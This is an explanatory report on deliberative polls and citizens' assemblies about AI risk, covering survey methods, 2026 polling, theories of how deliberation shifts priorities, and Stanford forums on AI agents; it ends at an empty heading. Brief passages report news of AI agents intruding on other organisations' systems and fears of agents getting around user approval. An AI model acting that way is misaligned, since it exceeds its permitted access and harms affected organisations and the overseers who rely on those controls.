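# Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI risk and long-term risk

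## How deliberative forums work and how they measure priorities

A deliberative poll surveys a random or representative sample of people before and after they read balanced material, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. A citizens' assembly is a group of people picked by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and agree on written recommendations, usually over several days. Political scientists call both mini-publics, a term that also covers citizens' juries and similar bodies. Governments have used mini-publics to consider abortion, same-sex marriage, town planning and climate change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 733 of them between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that works on assemblies.

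Artificial intelligence is a newer subject for mini-publics, and people disagree about which of its risks to worry about first. Some put catastrophic risk first, meaning the risk of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, up to human extinction. (Existential risk is narrower, and means extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Others start with present-day harms from AI, such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation or lost jobs. Mini-publics are one way to find out which way ordinary people lean once they have had time to think.

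Most forums on AI so far have asked participants about chatbots, AI agents, decision-making algorithms or a local council's use of software, and hardly any have asked about extinction or loss of control. If nobody mentions extinction in a forum about chatbots, that is weak evidence that participants think it unimportant, whereas an unprompted mention is stronger evidence that the person who raised it thinks it matters.

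### The deliberative poll, step by step

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to address a familiar weakness of ordinary polling. Most people have little reason to study an issue when their own opinion will change nothing, which the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. As a result, they make up a fair number of their answers to pollsters on the spot. Fishkin still surveyed a sample of the public, as an ordinary poll does, but changed the conditions under which people answer.

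The organisers first recruit a sample, often from a polling organisation's standing panel of randomly recruited people, and weight it so that characteristics such as age, education and region match the population. Everyone who agrees to take part fills in a first survey straight away, before seeing any material, because reading about a subject such as AI risk can change the opinions the survey is meant to measure.

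Organisers next prepare briefing materials, a document or video that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. They usually have people who disagree with one another check the materials for balance. A careless organiser can unintentionally determine the outcome at this step, because participants are unlikely to prioritise a risk that gets only one line in the briefing.

Participants then split into groups of about ten. A moderator keeps the discussion moving, encourages quiet participants to speak and offers no opinions. Software can moderate online groups. Researchers at Stanford University use a platform that puts speakers in a queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds and prompts people who have not spoken. Each group discusses the proposals and chooses one or two questions for the experts. A panel of experts with differing views answers those questions in a plenary session of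 all the groups.

At the end, each participant fills in the same survey again in private. Nobody asks the group to agree, so a participant can spend a weekend discussing catastrophic risks, decide that they are overblown, and record that view.

The results estimate what the public would think if everyone had gone through the same few days of deliberation. They don't forecast what the public will think next month, because almost none of the public will have taken part.

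### The control group and the difference in differences

Weeks can pass between the first and second surveys of a deliberative poll, and news during that time can change participants' views. In autumn 2026, for example, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI models called for a slowdown while President Trump pushed back, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). If a deliberative poll on AI had opened in early September and closed in October, its participants might well have changed their minds without any deliberation.

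Gradual shifts in public opinion matter too. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, after two years of gradual improvement. More people also have first-hand experience of the technology. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 68% reported using AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024.

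So the organisers recruit a control group: comparable people who answer the same surveys at the same times without taking part in the deliberation. Stanford's deliberative polls on AI have used them. Whatever the news does to opinion, it should do to both groups, and the researchers can subtract it. The subtraction is called the difference in differences:

effect of deliberation = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

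P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average answers before and after the event, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's averages in the same two surveys.

A hypothetical poll asks 500 participants and 500 controls to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is for government to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.

- The participants' average goes from 5.8 to 6.9, a rise of 1.1.
- The control group's average goes from 5.7 to 6.2, a rise of 0.5.
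- The difference in differences is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6.

Without the control group, the organisers would have reported a shift of 1.1 points, nearly half of which was due to the news rather than the deliberation. Comparing only the two groups' final scores would also overstate the effect, though by less, because 0.1 of the 0.7-point gap was there at the start.

The precision of the 0.6 estimate depends on how much the changes in individual answers vary. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.25, which puts the effect between 0.35 and 0.85. With 50 people in each group, which is closer to the size of many mini-publics, the margin grows to almost 0.8, and the same 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Both margins are slightly too narrow because participants in the same small group influence one another, so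 their answers are not independent.

The method assumes that participants' views would have changed as much as the control group's if they had not attended. Researchers can make this plausible by drawing both groups from the same panel and checking that they start out alike, but they cannot prove it. People who give up a weekend to discuss AI may also follow AI news more closely. If so, the news changes their views more, and the formula counts the extra change as an effect of deliberation. Who attends and whether the changes last are problems for every study of this kind.

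The formula also cannot separate the effects of different parts of the event. An effect of 0.6 might come from the briefing, a neighbour's story or one persuasive expert. To measure these effects separately, researchers need additional groups, such as one that reads the briefing but never meets.

### What a citizens' assembly produces instead

An assembly begins in much the same way. The organisers usually invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group resembles the community in age, sex, education and sometimes attitudes. National assemblies usually have 100 to 150 members and meet over several weekends, but local ones can be far smaller. Members hear from experts, campaigners and people with a stake in the issue, and talk in small groups with facilitators.

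The two formats end differently. A deliberative poll ends with a few hundred participants privately answering questions that the organisers wrote. In a citizens' assembly, as DemocracyNext defines it, members look for common ground and form collective recommendations for policy makers. They draft the text, debate and amend its wording, and adopt it by consensus or by a vote. The assembly's great advantage here is that its members can include concerns that no questionnaire anticipated.

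Members' priorities are hard to infer from an assembly's report, because drafting favors recommendations that most members can accept. If 40% of members think extinction from AI is the most important issue and the other 60% think it far-fetched, the report may well omit extinction and call for clear labels on AI-generated images, a measure that has unanimous support even though it is nobody's top priority. A report may also mention catastrophic risk because a few members care intensely about it and the rest see no harm in including it.

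Assemblies also seldom include a before-and-after survey, and even more rarely a control group. Their recommendations can show where members ended up but not, on their own, whether anyone changed their mind, since members might have endorsed every recommendation at the start.

### Concern, priority and sacrifice

The claim that people care more about AI catastrophe after deliberating could mean at least three things, and studies differ in which they measure. One set of questions in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published on 30 September, includes an example of each.

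Absolute concern is how serious or important people say a risk is when a pollster asks about it alone. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Such questions don't require people to choose between risks, so the same person can be very concerned about AI, nuclear war, the price of eggs and the local hospital.

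Relative priority is how people rank a risk against other problems that compete for attention or money. The Quinnipiac interviewers asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose misuse by humans, 52% to 33%. Respondents had to choose between two large dangers, but they did not have to weigh either against lost jobs or biased algorithms, which is the comparison that matters most for the debate over AI.

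The third measure is willingness to sacrifice, meaning what people would give up to reduce a risk. Most people (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. Slower development is a vague sacrifice, though, and most people probably expect it to fall on someone else. Support looks lower for stricter limits. When offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. An even tougher question would specify a sacrifice by the respondent, such as a tax or a two-year delay in getting a medicine.

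These measures can move separately, and even in opposite directions. The table below uses invented data to show one group's average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after a deliberation on AI.

| Problem | Concern before | Concern after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 6.5 | 7.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Lost jobs | 5.8 | 7.2 | 3 | 2 |
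| Loss of privacy | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4 | 4 |

Concern about catastrophe rises by one point, but catastrophe drops from second place to third because concern about jobs rises by 1.4 points. If concern about jobs had risen by only one point, to 6.8, catastrophe would have stayed second. Without misreporting the table, a campaigner on extinction could cite it as proof that deliberation makes people take the risk seriously, and a trade unionist could cite it as proof that deliberation turns people toward jobs.

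Something like this is quite likely in practice. Two days of reading and talking about AI will tend to make every problem with AI look bigger, so a rise in absolute concern about one problem alone is weak evidence about priorities. Only a study that covers both preventing catastrophe and addressing present-day harms can show directly whether deliberation shifts people's relative priorities toward one or the other.

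### Opinion on AI in autumn 2026, before any deliberation

Any forum that meets now will probably include many people who are already uneasy about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, ran from 24 to 28 September. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that 27% were content with the pace and 8% found it too slow.

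In February, 63% of respondents already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Only 19% were happy with the pace, and 16% chose "not sure", an option the other survey didn't offer. The two surveys differ in wording and season, so the comparison is tentative, but people without a settled view seem mostly to say they are happy with the pace when they can't answer "not sure". The share who say "too fast" seems fairly stable either way.

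According to *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll report of 18 September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances but concerned about jobs.

Respondents to the AP-NORC survey also rated priorities for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten said the same of protecting American workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. About half gave promoting innovation a high rating, and slightly fewer gave one to competing with China.

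The first two figures don't show whether respondents give catastrophe and present-day harm equal priority, because respondents could call as many goals important as they liked. The survey measured concern about each goal separately, not which one the same people would give up if they had to. "Human control" is also a vague phrase. One respondent may have a machine takeover in mind, and another a bank that lets software refuse loans. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers University survey, describes people as worried about AI making important decisions without human supervision, which is a much more ordinary concern than extinction.

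The same person can have both worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that the main concern was jobs, including Theusch's own, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which robots come back and kill people, and admitted having no idea where it would all end up.

Eight in ten people are already at the top of the scale on both counts, so deliberation can't raise either figure much. A forum that only repeated the AP-NORC questions could find almost no change, even if its members had completely reordered their priorities. To detect that shift, the organisers would have to make members choose between priorities.

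## Why deliberation might raise or lower the priority of catastrophic risk

If organisers did make members choose between preventing a catastrophe and dealing with present-day harms, it isn't obvious which way a few days of deliberation would push them. Political theorists have given reasons to expect deliberation to increase concern for the long term, and some have also explained why it might not. Most of this work is about future generations, so it is an imperfect guide to AI. A catastrophe ten years from now would mostly kill people who are alive today, including members of the assembly. Members could therefore want to prevent it partly to protect themselves, whereas concern about nuclear waste has to come from caring about posterity.

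### Reasons to expect a rise

*The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) describes three ways deliberation could make people take the future more seriously, all from the political scientist Michael MacKenzie.

One reason deliberation might change the priority of catastrophic risk is that members learn. They question experts about what a policy will do, whom it will affect and when, and so form a more realistic picture of its long-term effects. A member who thought of AI as a tool for writing school essays may learn that companies want AI to design its own successors. Learning should raise absolute concern about catastrophic risk among people who had never considered it, though it may lower concern among people whose ideas came from films. It has no fixed effect on relative priority, because experts will also discuss other problems, such as biased hiring software. Priority should shift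 toward whichever risk members had underestimated more.

Deliberation also requires members to justify their views to other people. "I want to keep my job" is a weak argument to put to strangers, while "nobody should gamble with everyone's lives" applies to all of them. Setälä expects arguments from general principles of justice, including justice between generations, to carry more weight in a group than in private. This can change how members rank risks even if their absolute concern about each one stays the same. It favors catastrophic risk over selfish concerns, such as a member's own electricity bill. It gives catastrophic risk much less advantage over discrimination, because a person refused a loan by a faulty program also has a claim of justice.

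The third is perspective-taking. Members spend hours listening to people unlike themselves, and the habit of seeing an issue from others' positions may extend to absent people, such as those not yet born. This should raise members' absolute concern about catastrophe, but it should raise the relative priority they give it only if the absent people they think of are mostly future ones. They might equally think of a call-centre worker in another country who is about to lose a job to AI.

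Setälä distinguishes two ways of failing future people. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong through ignorance or bias, while negligence means knowing their interests well enough but not giving them proper weight. Setälä thinks deliberation is a good remedy for misrepresentation but a more doubtful one for negligence, which is a problem of motivation. If that is right, deliberation should change how concerned people are about catastrophic risk more easily than how they rank it against other issues, and it should change their willingness to make sacrifices least of all.

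### Reasons to expect no change or a fall

Deliberation might lower the relative priority of catastrophic risk because future people cannot attend. A member whose employer uses software to time toilet breaks can describe the experience in a way the group will remember, but nobody can describe living in 2090. Setälä points out that future people have no names or faces, so their interests come up only in abstract and statistical terms, which arouse little empathy. Their interests may not come up at all, and nobody in the room would be wronged by the omission or complain about it. Members would then be about as concerned about catastrophe as before, but would rank it lower because other problems had better advocates.

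Distant outcomes are also uncertain. One expert may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, and members cannot settle who is right over a weekend. Some will take the disagreement as a reason to worry, so absolute concern could rise or fall. The priority of catastrophic risk relative to other issues seems more likely to fall, at least in a citizens' assembly, where members who disagree about the danger still have to agree on a text.

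Deliberation might also lower the priority of catastrophic risk because reducing it requires sacrifices from people alive now. Setälä expects claims on behalf of future generations to carry little weight when they go against the interests of a large majority of participants, and mentions a possible backlash. In the worst case, members become friends and confirm each other's bias toward the present. The measures of priority could then diverge sharply, with absolute concern rising as members learn about the danger and willingness to sacrifice falling as they learn what they would have to give up. The effect may be weaker for AI than for pensions or carbon taxes, because many people expect AI companies to pay most of the cost of slowing down.

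Organisers can try to counter this by having someone represent people who are absent. In a Japanese exercise that Setälä discusses, half of the participants took the role of future generations and wore costumes for it, which changed the group's policy priorities. In this method, called future design, participants imagine living in a later generation, or speak for it, before they decide. Researchers have tried a related idea in Finland's Satakunta region. Setälä also considers inviting children, but sees no guarantee that they care more about the future than adults do.

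### Extinction against jobs and children

Extinction may also be a poor subject for conversation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI keeps improving itself sounds far-fetched. And they engage most with information they can connect to their own lives, but no one has lived through an AI takeover. The paper contrasts this with nuclear weapons, since millions of people could still remember bombed cities when the film *The Day After* came out in 1983.

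An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find out which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents therefore had to choose between messages, which an ordinary rating scale does not require.

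Jobs scored highest. Children also scored very well, with the most consistent results across the theme's three messages. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This evidence measures relative priority, or something close to it, rather than absolute concern. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and the Quinnipiac survey found even wider concern about human survival. Many people evidently worry about extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling.

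It is less clear how far the result applies to a mini-public. The authors take extinction seriously and want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that work, and people may sign in response to a message about a problem they don't consider the most important. Respondents also read single sentences and didn't discuss them. An afternoon with an expert could greatly improve members' understanding of exponential growth. Discussion would do less to reduce the influence of personal experience and might well strengthen it, since members will tell each other stories about their work and their children.

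Since then, people have also read news stories about AI agents accessing systems they shouldn't. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, recounts incidents in which agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. An AI takeover is still without precedent, but with these incidents in the news, existential risk might score better in a message test today.

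On balance, the theory best supports the prediction that deliberation will make participants more concerned about catastrophic risk but leave its priority relative to other issues about the same or lower, unless the organisers do something to represent the people who are missing.

### Why the prediction matters to people who want the public to decide

Many people who want the public to have a say over AI seem confident that they know what the public would choose. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a handful of executives and officials making the decisions in private. Austin quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the technology's benefits, and argues that the vast majority of people would refuse that trade if asked. Polls offer some support for this. In one that Austin cites,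 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

Those answers came from people who had not deliberated. If deliberation lowers the relative priority of catastrophic risk, a campaigner who wants an assembly to help slow AI development may instead get one that recommends retraining schemes.

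Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make the fullest case for giving the public these decisions. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which they consider the most influential in the field. It combines the beliefs that technology should carry people beyond their present biology, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that affecting the far future can matter more than anything people do for the present. Under this approach's original definition of existential risk, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe because its technology had stopped advancing. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they think it is dangerous for a small, unrepresentative group to act on this view for everyone.

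They offer three reasons to democratise. The first is that humanity's future is a communal project, so anyone who leaves out most people's views needs a very good argument for it. The second is that diverse groups judge better. Here they draw on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group of individually better ones. The third is that democracy works as a fail-safe against extreme measures, such as those in Nick Bostrom's discussion of a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon. Governments have often abused emergency powers, and a threat of extinction would justify almost any power.

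Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary people to take catastrophe seriously because voters are unlikely to tolerate a risk that could kill a large part of the electorate. They also report that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act when they engage closely with a subject. But they think it vanishingly unlikely that citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. Their argument therefore implies that citizens would give high priority to catastrophes that threaten people now alive and low priority to the loss of an enormous future population.

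The gap between these is very large. For example, suppose a policy reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million.

- Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, it saves 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 lives in expectation.
- Counting 10¹⁶ future people, a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite from the field, it saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives, which is more than everyone now alive.

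Two members of an assembly could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by a factor of more than a million about how much a policy to reduce AI risk is worth. An assembly could therefore understand the risk and still rank the policy below malaria nets.

Someone who accepts Cremer and Kemp's first reason should be content with whatever priority the public gives catastrophic risk. But the case for assemblies as a way to make humanity safer depends on deliberation raising that priority, or at least not lowering it.

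In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed futures assemblies, permanent citizens' assemblies with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. MacKenzie's proposal, as Setälä describes it, is stronger. It would create a second chamber of parliament, filled by lottery, that could scrutinise every bill for its effect on future generations and delay it. An explicit mandate ensures that the future is discussed, but it also makes the assembly's conclusions less informative about the effect of deliberation, because members whose job is to speak for future people will presumably do so whether or not deliberation changed their minds.

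Even an institution with a mandate can be abolished. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001, with some power to delay policy, but abolished the post after a single parliamentary term. The official objection was about legitimacy, but Setälä suspects that some of the commissioner's views had conflicted with strong present-day interests.

Other campaigners leave the choice of topic open. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Connected by Data, a campaign group, acts as its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In 2026 the Track published a white paper and recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance, and held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its stated goals are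 global dialogue, local action and collective intelligence, none of which concerns a particular risk. If people do give concrete issues priority over abstract ones, communities that choose their own topics will mostly start with schools and work.

A shared framework could change that. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several models for global deliberation, including a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework and feed into one report. Whoever writes the framework would decide whether it includes catastrophic risk.

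### A global assembly to set the pace

The most ambitious plan is for a global citizens' assembly to help set the speed at which the most powerful AI develops. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed it in September 2026 in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. With Andrew Sorota, they had already made the case for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

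On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators access to their companies similar to an employee's. Yet the race continues because each lab fears the other labs, and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. The race between labs is connected to the race between countries, since "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding rules.

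Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people would call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only when they stop trusting the others. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country could get by racing ahead.

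Some invented payoffs make the difference between the two games clearer. The table gives the value to one lab of each outcome.

| | Rival keeps to the pace | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps to the pace | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will keep to the pace with probability p, keeping to it is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping to the pace is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. The lab can reach that point by becoming more confident in its rival, without becoming more virtuous. Confidence is harder to get with more players, though. A lab that is 90% sure of each of four rivals, independently, is only 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), just below the two-thirds it needs.

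Landemore and Tang look for assurance instead of force, and they say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The independent evaluators could begin to supply the verification. But evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge them by risk thresholds that the labs wrote, will not reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Ordinary people can't inspect a model themselves, so the assembly would presumably set or approve the thresholds, hear the evaluators and tell the world whether everyone was keeping to the pace.

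The 3 in the table depends on a judgment about catastrophe. Suppose a lone lead would be worth 5 if it were safe, a catastrophe would subtract 20, and racing carries a 10% chance of one. The lead is then worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3. If the lab puts the chance at 2%, the lead is worth 4.6, more than the 4 it would get from a shared slowdown. Racing is then the better choice even against a completely trustworthy rival. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, which even a credible witness could not resolve.

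Deliberation's effect on members' priorities matters because it could change how they vote on the pace of AI development. Members who conclude that catastrophe is unlikely, or less urgent than poverty, could reasonably vote for a faster pace.

Credibility is also a problem for a global assembly. If its 100 members were chosen by a worldwide lottery, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. An American president seems unlikely to slow AI development on that assembly's advice, and the Chinese government seems unlikely to let the 17 Chinese members speak freely. Assigning seats by country would ease the first problem but make the assembly look more like the United Nations.

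DemocracyNext has questioned proposals for a global assembly on AI and argued for local and regional engagement. A local assembly is easier to organise, but it can do very little about a race between superpowers.

### Small probabilities, the agenda and the clock

Critics of all these plans can say that ordinary people are bad at judging small probabilities, and may ignore a 1% chance of disaster or become obsessed with it. Cremer and Kemp deny that the public's biases make it unconcerned about catastrophe, and note that the usual complaint about citizens' views on nuclear power and genetically modified crops is that they are too cautious. This doesn't answer the objection that the public may exaggerate small risks.

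Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they discuss the experts. They argue that nobody knows how to check the accuracy of the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. They add that how much risk to accept, and in return for what, is partly a question of values. The 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests a division of labour along these lines. An assembly would set the limits within which officials may act, and later review whether they had acted legitimately. Members would still need to understand the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which a good briefing can teach.

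Some supporters of assemblies worry about who controls the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 Americans who would train for three months and then select three AI "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. The council would not draft any constitutions itself, but would choose from a pool supplied partly by frontier labs. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials. Even if the council deliberated well, it might have no way to recommend that a company not build the model.

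The standard reply is that organisers can have people on opposing sides jointly oversee the briefing, publish everything, and let members call their own witnesses and add items to the agenda. These measures probably help, but studies of agenda effects in real forums are a better guide to whether they work than the organisers' good intentions.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people behave together. Assemblies meet for a limited period, whereas a slowdown in AI might have to last for years. A permanent body like the one John and MacAskill propose would last longer, but it would still need parties, unions or movements to make politicians listen.

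Time is the objection that Landemore takes most seriously. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay with Tang, concedes that there may not be enough of it for a full global process, and proposes three stages that run at different speeds:

- Within months, AI models would consult people around the world through the big chatbot platforms and produce a first draft of what AI should do and never do.
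- People would then deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
- Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the result.

If time ran out early, there would at least be a draft. The first stage is feasible because Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

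Landemore acknowledges that the quick version would consult only chatbot users, and that the models summarising their views would belong to the companies in question. An investigation by *The Economist* found that AI models' responses often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Landemore suggests having several models work together, to create a record of where their outputs differ, and relying on the slower stages to correct the draft.

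The quick version also leaves out some of MacKenzie's mechanisms, because a person who talks to a chatbot may learn something but does not have to justify a view to other people or hear how their lives differ. The first draft would therefore mostly record the priorities people already had, and later assemblies would start from that text. The 2026 essay on what assemblies should decide offers a simpler way to save time, which is to convene an assembly before an emergency so that officials already know their limits when they have to act fast.

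## Deliberative polls on AI with control groups

Deliberative polls with control groups come closest to isolating how deliberation affects opinion about AI. The main ones come from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) counts 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants on Stanford's online platform by the end of 2025, covering a wide range of topics.

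*Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its work on AI, includes forums on chatbots and on AI agents, and a Taiwanese poll on using AI to improve the integrity of information. These polls can show how far a few hours or days of discussion move opinion on AI's more ordinary problems, and how much opinion would have changed anyway. They can't directly test the prediction that deliberation raises concern about catastrophe without raising the priority people give it, because nothing on the list is about extinction or loss of control.

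### Software that makes decisions about people

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberative poll on the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a law that covered predictive algorithms, such as software that scores job applicants or screens tenants, but not generative AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build predictive systems and those that use them.

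All of these topics concern present-day harms. A participant who thought lawmakers should worry about superintelligence instead could have said so in the small group, but could not have recorded that view under any of the survey topics. Even a large rise in support for the Colorado law would not show whether participants thought it more urgent than preventing a catastrophe.

The lab's summary describes the samples and the agenda but doesn't report changes in opinion. The sample sizes roughly indicate how small a change the poll could detect. In an earlier Stanford forum on chatbots, the pattern of statistically significant results implies that changes in individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the same is true here, the 95% margin of error on a difference in differences is about 0.55 points for the national sample and 1.1 points for Colorado.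 The Colorado sample could therefore easily miss a real shift of one point, which would have been one of the largest in the chatbot forum.

Within a year of the participants' deliberations, Colorado's legislature removed many of the law's main provisions. A bill passed in 2026 ended companies' duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that companies using AI systems covered by the law run risk management programmes, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organisation. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the federal pressure on the state during the negotiations. A presidential executive order in December 2025 criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and a federal lawsuit challenged Colorado's law as unconstitutional.

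### AI agents and two meanings of control

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 was a deliberative poll about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. It involved 503 people in the United States and India, according to *People Shaping AI*, an announcement by Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on the poll, and academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

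Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as privacy protections or requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapted to their culture, as long as the agents asked about it rather than guessing from the user's location or language.

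Participants repeatedly asked for control, by which they meant a user's control over an assistant. A user has this kind of control if, for example, an agent asks before paying the bills. These requests are not evidence about loss of control. People who worry about losing control of AI fear a system that gets around the approval step, for instance, or one that so many institutions depend on that nobody dares to switch it off.

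The forum's main finding shows what people would accept if the safeguards worked, but not how likely they thought the safeguards were to fail or how bad they thought a failure would be. Two participants could both favour letting today's agents move money with the user's approval, even if one believed the approval rule would fail only once in a million cases and the other believed a capable enough agent would eventually defeat it.

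Some of this openness to medical agents with safeguards probably existed before the deliberation, since few people would be less willing to use an agent because it had safeguards. The Stanford announcement reports the finding without figures or a comparison with a control group, so it is unclear how much deliberation contributed.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a second round for 2026 with more companies and a wider range of topics. Participants in that round will have heard the 2026 news about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. If they bring up loss of control while discussing shopping and scheduling, that will be better evidence of concern than anything in the 2025 results.

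Meta had already held a forum with Stanford on AI agents in October 2024. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 people in the control groups. The participants considered 19 proposals on how agents should treat their users, such as whether an agent should remember a user's past behaviour by default or only when the user chooses.

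In several of the five countries, participants became much more positive about AI's benefits. Fewer agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people to be creative. But participants also became less convinced that AI will make people feel less lonely. They were uncomfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if the user could not see what the agents were doing. As in the later forum, the proposals dealt with privacy, consent and transparency, and none concerned an agent that escapes human control altogether.

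### The chatbot forum of 2023

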